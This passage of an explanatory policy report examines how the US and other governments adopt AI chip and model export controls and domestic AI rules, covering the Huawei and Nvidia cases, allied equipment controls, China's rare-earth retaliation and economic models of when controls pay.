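# When governments adopt AI export controls and domestic AI rules

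## The measures and who has the power to adopt them

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a good, software or technology abroad, or to foreign persons, without government permission. Since 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. In June 2026 it applied an export control to AI models for the first time. Governments also make rules for AI at home. Some of these rules require developers to report accidents, test their models or file them with a regulator before release, while others rely only on developers' promises.

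Governments adopt some AI measures and drop others that look much the same. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses, issued a rule that would have limited Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. Four months later a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but in November 2026 the same administration put its own restriction on the practice into force. The four competing explanations for such choices are rivalry between states, the interests of the industry that would bear the cost, shocks that arrive when somebody has already written a proposal, and the legal powers that officials happen to hold. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of the measures themselves.

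### What export controls restrict

Chips are the best-known target of export controls. A chip control needs a performance threshold, which gives designers a reason to make chips that fall just short of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes how this happened with chips from the American firm Nvidia. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then cut the speed at which the chips pass data to one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS based the threshold instead on total processing performance, a score computed from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works on, and performance density, which relates that score to the chip's size. Nvidia responded with another chip, the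 H20.

Controls on chipmaking equipment target China's ability to make such chips itself. They cover lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and BIS has at times controlled chip-design software too. American sales of this equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not make all of these machines, so it negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with its own.

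Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers, so anyone who copies them has the model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS never enforced that control and formally deleted it in November 2026.

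Remote access is the use of chips or models over a network, without the hardware or the model's files changing hands. A Chinese developer that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in a third country. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that route, as described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 scores a little under 16,000 on Nvidia's published speeds, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips. Data centres that share their workload over a network count as one. Operators already above the threshold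 have 90 days to obtain a licence. The licence requirement applies to the chip and its use, so BIS did not have to argue that renting out a computer is itself an export.

The remaining kind of control restricts dealings with particular companies, whatever the goods, mainly through the Entity List. *EAR Part 744*, a BIS training presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, describes the list as a register of persons whom the government reasonably believes to be involved, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. Companies can easily get around the list. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that BIS had listed, sold its Honor phone business to a consortium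 tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. The list also depends on officials adding names to it. S&P Global (2026), reporting on a congressional hearing in July, cited a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that BIS had made no additions since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

### From statute to penalty

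All of these controls have the same legal basis, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power to the president, currently through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The 2018 Act has no expiry date, but Congress repeatedly let the earlier statutes lapse, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for nearly all of the period from 1994 to 2018.

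Under the Act, BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations. Nearly everything of American origin is "subject to" these regulations, but does not necessarily need a licence. To find out whether an item needs one, an exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number, a description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips fall under number 3A090. The exporter then checks the destination. An item not on the list may still need a licence because of who will use it or what they will use it for, under provisions that BIS calls catch-all controls.

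If the answer is yes, there is a licence requirement, meaning the exporter must get government permission before that particular export. Commerce has nine days from registering an application to decide it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may each review it, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disputes go first to a committee of officials, then to one of assistant secretaries, and then to a board of cabinet secretaries, who vote. The departments must finish within 90 days, but a board member who loses the vote can appeal to the president, who has no deadline.

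A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to a formality, depending on how BIS reviews applications. BIS may presume denial, presume approval, or decide case by case, so a government can reverse its policy without changing the control list. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. The chip still needed a licence, but BIS would now review applications case by case. A 25 percent tariff took effect the same day. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that the tariff would presumably apply to the chips when they entered the United States for compulsory laboratory tests on their way to China. Taxing the chips as imports has a legal advantage, because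 the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. The Congressional Research Service had pointed to that ban after an August 2025 arrangement under which the government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds from H20 sales.

A criminal violation of US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold its tools from 2015 to 2021 to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. It pleaded guilty in July 2025, four years after the last sale, and paid about $213 million to settle the criminal and civil charges.

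### Exports that never leave the country, and goods that were never in it

Two rules carry American controls well beyond the ordinary meaning of "export".

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence to show a foreign employee a controlled design in California. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all the applications it received, and about 44 percent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department extended this idea to AI models when it ordered Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's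 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff.

The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. *Out of Control*, a law-journal comment critical of the rule's growth, dates it to 1959. It became famous when it was used against Huawei. *BIS's Expansion of Foreign Direct Product Rule Targeting Huawei* (Mark, 2020) explains that on 15 May 2020 BIS began to require foreign companies that use American equipment or technology to obtain a licence before selling chips to Huawei or its affiliates. Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on some American equipment, so the rule could bind even a factory in Taiwan. But the Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei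 later used other design firms as intermediaries to have its Ascend AI chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

### The is-informed letter

Most export controls begin with a published rule, but BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The name comes from the catch-all controls, which bind exporters who know of a forbidden end use or whom BIS "informs" of one. A letter informs only its recipient, whereas publication on the Entity List informs everybody.

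BIS had used is-informed letters for years before applying them to AI models. It sent them to chip companies shortly before the rule of 7 October 2022. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer described this pattern as a way to get ahead of slower rulemaking on new technology. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 also seems to have come by letter, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China, then withdrew the requirement in July. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the usual letter as private, concerned with specific buyers, and often followed by a public restriction.

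Letters are attractive because they are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, the departments that review licence applications. The letter to Anthropic had no interagency review. It arrived at 5.21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for all its customers the same day because it could not tell foreign users from American ones.

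There is serious doubt that the law stretches that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries. Tongele and colleagues list ten such countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreign persons worldwide.

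The order also departed from BIS's past practice in treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and in treating remote access as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told industry that giving somebody remote access to software, without handing over the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown read it as evidence that BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt. The firm also granted that BIS's fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, because the models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had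 sued to have the order set aside. Commerce had meanwhile exempted a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and after about two and a half weeks of negotiation it partly reversed the restriction.

### Measures at home, from promises to liability

Domestic measures do not rest on a single statute. They can be ranked by how much choice they leave the developer. Most of the examples below come from *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China to support its case that America has room to regulate more.

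A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty if a company ignores it. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may show the government a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) up to 30 days before release. Companies may still be under pressure to take part. Kessler told the House committee that they now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay away.

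Transparency and incident-reporting laws require developers to disclose what they do and what goes wrong, but let them decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American example. Audit requirements add a check by an outsider. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, a much narrower subject than the dangers of frontier models.

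Some rules require developers to test their models. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess risks and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The EU has the power to enforce this article from 2 August 2026.

China requires every public-facing generative AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The figure shows that the procedure can handle large numbers, but judging how strict it is would also require knowing how many models the regulator turned away or delayed.

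A power to block a release goes further, because officials can use it against a model that has met every other requirement. The current American example is the June letter to Anthropic, which was issued under export law but had the effect of a product recall. Anthropic objected to the method more than to the power. In its statement, the company supported letting the government block unsafe deployments under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

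Liability is at the top of this ranking because a developer cannot discharge it by filing a form or passing a test, though it is an awkward fit because it stops nothing in advance. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and makes their developers strictly liable, so an injured person need not prove negligence. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

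### Who can adopt what

In the United States five kinds of actor can adopt AI measures, and they need very different amounts of agreement from others.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Commerce Secretary or BIS | An existing statute | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| Agency rule | BIS | An existing statute and publication | Remote access to chips, November 2026 |
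| Executive order | President | An existing statute, if it is to bind companies | Voluntary review of models, June 2026 |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | A majority in both houses and a signature, or enough votes to override a veto | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 |
| State law | State legislature and governor | No federal law that displaces it | California's SB 53, 2026 |

Agency rules vary in how quickly they take effect. In July 2024 BIS proposed two rules on foreign military, intelligence and security users and invited comments until October. It received about 70 and was still reviewing them when Tongele and colleagues prepared their presentation. By contrast, BIS issued the remote-access rule of November 2026 as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The agency that signs a rule may not have written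 it. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed its release.

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the president authority over them. President Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese chips and AI bound investors through a Treasury rule issued in 2024. The June 2026 order on frontier models relies on companies' consent and states that it does not create a licensing scheme.

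Congress can create powers that no official yet has, but it needs the votes and the time to pass a law. For export controls it usually uses the annual defence authorisation act, which it is expected to pass every year and to which members attach other measures. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* records that the 2018 Act became law this way. The bill for fiscal year 2027 may do the same for three acts on chip exports, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Its negotiated text includes all three, but it still awaited final votes in both houses on 9 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report.

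States have no comparable role in export control, because foreign commerce is a federal matter. But they have wide powers over AI companies that do business within their borders, unless Congress overrides state law with federal law (preemption). New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, applies from 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026.

American law gives officials more power to keep an AI product from foreigners than to keep one from Americans. For exports, officials have a permanent statute and a staffed agency, and they can impose controls by a letter that takes effect the same day. No comparable federal statute exists for a model that an official thinks is too dangerous for Americans to use. In June 2026, export-control powers had the effect of restricting use within the United States.

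### Chronology, 2018 to December 2026

- **13 August 2018:** The Export Control Reform Act becomes law as part of the annual defence act.
- **15 May 2020:** BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule; in May it announces that it will not enforce it.
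- **April 2025:** BIS requires licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China; it approves such sales in August.
- **January 2026:** California's SB 53, on frontier-model safety, takes effect.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves H200 sales to China to case-by-case review.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump orders a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models.
- **12 June 2026:** Commerce requires a licence for any foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
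- **2 August 2026:** The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models begin.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.
- **8 December 2026:** Congressional negotiators release a defence bill that contains three acts on chip exports.

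## The first view: governments act when a rival depends on what they control

The first view is that governments use export controls to compete with other states, restricting a technology when a rival would gain power from it and can't get it elsewhere. The political scientists Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim call the pressure behind such decisions an "innovation imperative". They argue that a dominant state has a strong reason to intervene when a rising power's technology threatens its military advantage or the international order (summarised in Aggarwal and Reddie, 2025, *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*).

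American officials have described their policy in much the same terms. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

### When it pays to refuse a sale

Chip companies and their Chinese customers both expect to gain from trade. The reason to stop them is that their trade can harm others. It makes the buyer's country richer and more capable, and that country can turn some of the gain into military strength. Political scientists call this effect a security externality. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, argue that it explains why free trade is more likely within military alliances than across them, since an ally's extra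 strength does no harm and may help. Their data, covering eighty years from 1905, supported the claim. Other tests gave mixed results, as Long (2003) reports in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, so the effect of alliances on trade in general is less certain than the logic suggests.

Whether a government should allow a sale depends partly on how the two countries split the gains. Suppose a sale of chips creates gains of $40 billion, and officials in the exporting country believe that every $1 billion the rival gains will cost them $0.5 billion in extra defence spending. If the exporting country keeps $25 billion and the rival gets $15 billion, the extra defence spending is $7.5 billion, so the government should allow the sale. If the exporting country keeps only $10 billion and the rival gets $30 billion, the extra defence spending is $15 billion, which is more than the country gains.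 The government then does better to forbid the sale, although its own companies lose money.

Other suppliers can reverse that answer. Suppose the rival could replace 80 percent of its $30 billion gain by buying elsewhere. A refusal would then deprive it of only $6 billion, which saves the exporting country $3 billion in defence spending and still costs it $10 billion in trade. In general, a refusal pays when

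*w* × (1 − *s*) × *R* > *E*

where *R* is the rival's gain from the sale, *E* is the exporting country's gain, *s* is the share of *R* that other suppliers would replace, and *w* is the harm that each unit of the rival's gain does. With the 10–30 split, the control makes sense only if other suppliers could replace less than a third of what the rival loses.

Companies can estimate *E* from their sales, but nobody can measure *w* because it depends on guesses about future wars and how much a given chip would matter in them. An official who already wants a control can therefore justify it by assuming a high *w*. The share that others can supply is easier to check, and most of the evidence for and against the first view concerns it.

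### Dependence as leverage

A state can also use a rival's dependence to get something from that rival. The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), after Nazi Germany had used trade to pressure its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Bulgaria sent more than half of its exports to Germany, but trade with Bulgaria made up only about one percent of Germany's trade, so ending it would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

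Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, make Hirschman's idea more precise. A target gives in to a threat only if giving in would hurt it less than the punishment, so the damage a state can threaten limits what it can demand. A threat to stop selling does little damage if the target can find a substitute. In their example, withholding the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines from China gives power only as long as China can neither buy nor build something close to them. They add that a country that expects a cut-off starts making the goods at home, which weakens the threat before anyone carries it out. Hirschman had similarly noticed that states use trade to stockpile goods and shift their purchases to reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, sees the same behavior in today's stockpiling of rare earths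 and the push for self-sufficiency in chips.

A government may restrict a rival's access to a technology to keep the rival weak or to bargain for a concession. If it wants to keep the rival weak, it will maintain the control whatever the rival offers, but if it wants a concession, it will lift the control once it gets one. The first view covers both aims, so it is important to ask which one each control served.

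Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries, and *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends his argument to networks. Companies looking for efficiency tend to route their business through a few hubs, because a supplier or service with many users attracts more of them. Banks around the world, for instance, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that had about 11,000 member institutions by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect. In this report, a chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few firms or countries control and that others cannot soon replace.

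A state that controls a hub can use it against a rival only if it also has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies there. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States used its position in the internet to collect intelligence but had no legal means of cutting other countries off from it. Where several states share the hubs, they have to agree before using them. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no government can close the market to a rival.

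### CoCom, the Cold War precedent

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included Japan and nearly all of NATO. Their representatives met in Paris, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods, and needed unanimity to add an item or allow an exception. No treaty bound them, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

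CoCom's members shortened its lists while the Cold War was still dangerous, so rivalry alone does not explain export controls. They cut the lists heavily in 1954 under British pressure, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter treatment of China that dated from the Korean War. Western Europe traded far more with the communist countries than the United States did, so each item on the list cost it more. In the terms of the example, *E* was larger for Britain than for the United States, and Britain's *E* mattered because CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous.

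CoCom also showed how much damage a single supplier could do. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and computer controls that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The committee closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, as one would expect from the first view. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia can block its decisions. When the United States decided to restrict chips in 2022, it had no committee of allies that could coordinate the restrictions.

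### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

The United States learned where the chokepoints in the chip industry were after first misjudging one. By 2019 Huawei had 27.5 percent of the world market for 5G base stations, the radio equipment of the newest mobile networks, a little less than Sweden's Ericsson. American officials feared that Chinese law could force Huawei to hand over data that crossed its equipment, and that weak security would let in other hackers. No American company made competing base stations, so Washington could not support a national champion. It restricted Huawei's supplies instead, as Bown (2020) explains in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to sell chips to Huawei or design software to HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary.

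Huawei bought its chips in Taiwan and South Korea. Bown found that American sales made up only about 5 percent of China's chip imports, so American sellers had little market power. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, examined more than 50 critical chip components of a 5G radio network and concluded that only three might be hard to find outside the United States. The association opposed the controls and had a strong incentive to stress the alternatives, but Huawei did find other suppliers, which supports the association's count.

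The more important dependence was on American tools, which Taiwanese and Korean factories needed to make chips. Three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supplied more than 40 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and three US-based companies supplied about 85 percent of its chip-design software. In May 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to make factories such as TSMC's choose between American tools and Huawei's orders, and it tightened the rule in August. TSMC chose to keep its access to the tools. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.

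The equipment makers disliked this as much as the chip companies had disliked the first measure. Their association, SEMI, estimated that $17 billion in sales to customers unconnected with Huawei had been lost by the summer of 2020, and warned that foreign buyers would start designing American technology out of their products. The US government went ahead anyway, which supports the claim that a security motive can outweigh an industry's objections.

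The 2019 measure fits the first view less well, because the government acted on a dependence that did not exist. According to Bown, policymakers understood the limits of their leverage only after they had decided to use it. The view could still hold if it concerns what officials believe about a rival's dependence, but that makes it harder to test, since beliefs are less well documented than trade. The government's next step supports the view, because officials corrected the mistake within about a year by targeting a stage of the supply chain with fewer substitutes.

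### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, see the discovery of the equipment chokepoint in the Huawei case as key to the controls that followed. On 7 October 2022, BIS moved from restricting one company to restricting China's whole advanced chip sector, and it revised the rules a year later.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
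|---|---|---|
| AI chips that need a licence | Processing score of 4,800 or more, and data transfer of 600 gigabytes a second or more | Score of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| Chip factories in China that cannot get American equipment or help without a licence | Processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below; flash memory with 128 layers or more | The same limits, with more types of machine on the control list |
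| Reach of the chip controls | China | China, dozens of other countries, and companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country |

The processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992, slightly over the limit. BIS added the transfer speed condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, which must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A800 avoided the controls only because its transfer speed was below the limit.

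The 2023 rule dropped the transfer-speed test, so it covered the A800. It added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from building a powerful system out of many small chips that each fell below the limit. It also created a lower tier of controls, starting at a score of 2,400 for most chips and 1,600 for denser ones. Nvidia's H20 scores 2,368 and has a density of about 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would have put it in that tier.

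The 2022 rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if they supplied nothing of American origin. Chinese factories relied on engineers from the American toolmakers to install and maintain their machines, so the rule cut off expertise as well as equipment.

The chip industry has more chokepoints than most. Bown and Wang report that TSMC made 92 percent of the world's chips below 10 nanometres and Samsung made the other 8 percent. Both relied on ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, dominated the supply of chipmaking equipment. China had no leading company at any stage of the supply chain, and SMIC, its main contract chipmaker, was several years behind TSMC.

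BIS justified the 2022 rule by saying that China used advanced computing chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Sullivan's speech implied a broader aim, to lead in technology for its own sake. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a game-theory study, leans towards the broader reading. It describes a change from containing China's rise to imposing heavy costs on it, and models the United States as moving first and leaving China to choose among bad responses. Either motive fits the first view, because in both cases the United States gives up sales to hold a rival back.

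The rule's limits test the first view better than its stated aims do. BIS exempted Chinese factories that made older kinds of chips. The first view explains this exemption well, because China could already make those chips in large volumes and a control would have achieved little. But those factories also bought a lot from American toolmakers, so an explanation based on industry interests would predict the same exemption. The first view also doesn't explain why the rule came in October 2022, since China had already depended on foreign chips for years and some proposals for using that dependence were also years old.

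### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict equipment

Bown and Wang note that American controls on chipmaking equipment would have been ineffective alone. If Applied Materials had to stop selling to a Chinese factory but Tokyo Electron did not, the main effect would be to move the order from California to Japan. In the example's terms, the United States needed its allies' help to lower *s*.

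The restrictions began with ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, let a licence to export one to China lapse, and none ever reached a Chinese customer. China could still buy the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light and can make fairly advanced chips if a factory prints each layer in several passes. After October 2022 American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those machines too. The three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published no text.

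In March 2023, Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, and they took effect on 23 July. The Dutch licence requirement for advanced deep ultraviolet machines took effect on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

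Farrell and Newman's argument fits this episode closely, since three states held the hubs and had to coordinate. It is less clear that the Netherlands and Japan acted because they saw China as a rival. They may have acted mainly because they depended on the United States for military protection and for parts in their machines, and because Washington could have extended its own rules to their exports. Bown and Wang note that Japan's reliance on American military protection helped Washington impose trade terms on it in the 1980s. If the same thing happened in 2023, the allies' dependence on the United States, rather than China's dependence on them, explains their controls.

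The delay gave Chinese companies most of a year to stock up, and China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023. In August of that year, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made using deep ultraviolet equipment. American and allied rules still differ in places, and the MATCH Act in the pending US defence bill is an attempt to align them.

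### China's turn

China answered the Dutch controls within weeks by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. According to Bown and Wang, China produced 98 percent of the world's gallium in 2022. Farrell and Newman had predicted in 2019 that states under such pressure would try to use network effects against their more powerful adversaries.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These metals are used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. Within two months, some car factories in the United States and elsewhere had stopped work for lack of magnets. The United States responded in May with its own restrictions, including the licence requirement for chip-design software.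 It dropped that requirement in July after China agreed to allow more rare earth exports.

The sequence repeated in the autumn on a larger scale. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List to any business they owned by half or more. The rule would have closed an easy way round the list, and it covered thousands more Chinese companies. On 9 October China's commerce ministry added five more rare earths to its control list. It also announced a requirement much like the US foreign direct product rule: foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods made abroad if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The ministry would review applications connected with processors at 14 nanometres or below case by case.

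Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and President Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licence requirements, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.

At first sight this refutes the first view. The rivalry was as intense as ever, Chinese companies still depended on American technology, and Washington suspended a control six weeks after adopting it. But the simple example left out retaliation. If the rival can impose a cost *C* in return, a refusal pays only when

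*w* × (1 − *s*) × *R* > *E* + *C*

With the 10–30 split and no other suppliers, a control saved $15 billion and cost $10 billion. If the rival can do $8 billion of damage in return, the cost rises to $18 billion and the government should hold back, even if the rival's ambitions haven't changed. On this reading, the truce fits an extended version of the view, in which governments act when a rival depends on them more than they depend on the rival.

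Washington's concessions support that reading. It suspended a rule that broadened the Entity List but left the 2022 and 2023 chip rules in force, as a government would if it regarded the chip rules as a means of denial and the newer rule as something it could trade. The fear of retaliation also seems to have lasted, which would explain the long gap in additions to the Entity List. China now met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, because it had the hub and, since 2020, a general export control law with which to use it.

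Two facts weaken the case. The Busan agreement also covered tariffs, farm purchases and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, so nobody can say how much of the American concession was made in exchange for rare earths. And in November 2026, BIS put the remote-access rule into force against Chinese companies, although China still refined most of the world's rare earths. A defender of the view would have to show that stockpiles and new mines had made Chinese retaliation less damaging by then, or that American officials expected Beijing to tolerate the rule.

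### What the view predicts

The amended view is useful only if it can predict when controls will appear. Otherwise its defenders can attribute every new control to the rival's dependence and every suspension to the rival's leverage. In its strict form, the view predicts that controls will concentrate on goods with few suppliers and clear military uses, and that they will tighten when officials find a loophole the rival can use. It also predicts that a government that shares a chokepoint with allies will negotiate with them before or soon after it acts. Controls will loosen if the rival develops substitutes or gains a chokepoint of its own, and allies will get easier treatment than rivals throughout.

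The record up to 2023 fits most of this view, but some later decisions fit badly. The June 2026 order that cut off access to Anthropic's models covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, whose gains pose little threat according to Gowa and Mansfield. Officials soon exempted some trusted partners, but on this view we would expect exemptions from the start.

The strongest evidence against this view would be a government relaxing a control while the rival still depends on the product and has offered or threatened nothing in return, particularly if a company that stood to profit had asked for the change. The decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, announced less than six weeks after the truce, is the obvious candidate. It would also weaken the view if controls regularly followed Washington's political calendar more closely than Chinese progress.

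This view predicts little about domestic rules. A rival's dependence gives California no reason to make developers report safety incidents. At most, competition might discourage such rules, if officials fear they would slow American companies. Few scholars of economic statecraft expect rivalry alone to explain state intervention. Aggarwal and Reddie list it as one of five influences, alongside market conditions, domestic politics, the nature of the technology and international agreements.

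## The second view: the affected industry decides what passes

President Trump approved H200 sales to China while Chinese companies were still short of strong AI chips, which is hard to explain by rivalry alone. According to the second view, an export control survives only if the companies whose sales it reduces accept it, fail to organise against it, or lose to other companies that want it.

### Concentrated costs and spread benefits

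The argument goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little. In the earlier example, refusing a sale cost the exporting country $10 billion and saved it $15 billion in defence spending. If four companies bear the whole loss, each loses $2.5 billion and has good reason to hire lobbyists. The saving, spread over about 340 million Americans, comes to $44 each. Few people would campaign for $44, and those who might can leave it to others, because they get the saving whether or not they campaign.

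Economists have built models on this idea by assuming that officials care about both national welfare and the support of organised groups. The best known is Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994). In a much simplified version, a control passes when

*a* × *N* > *L* − *D* − *P*

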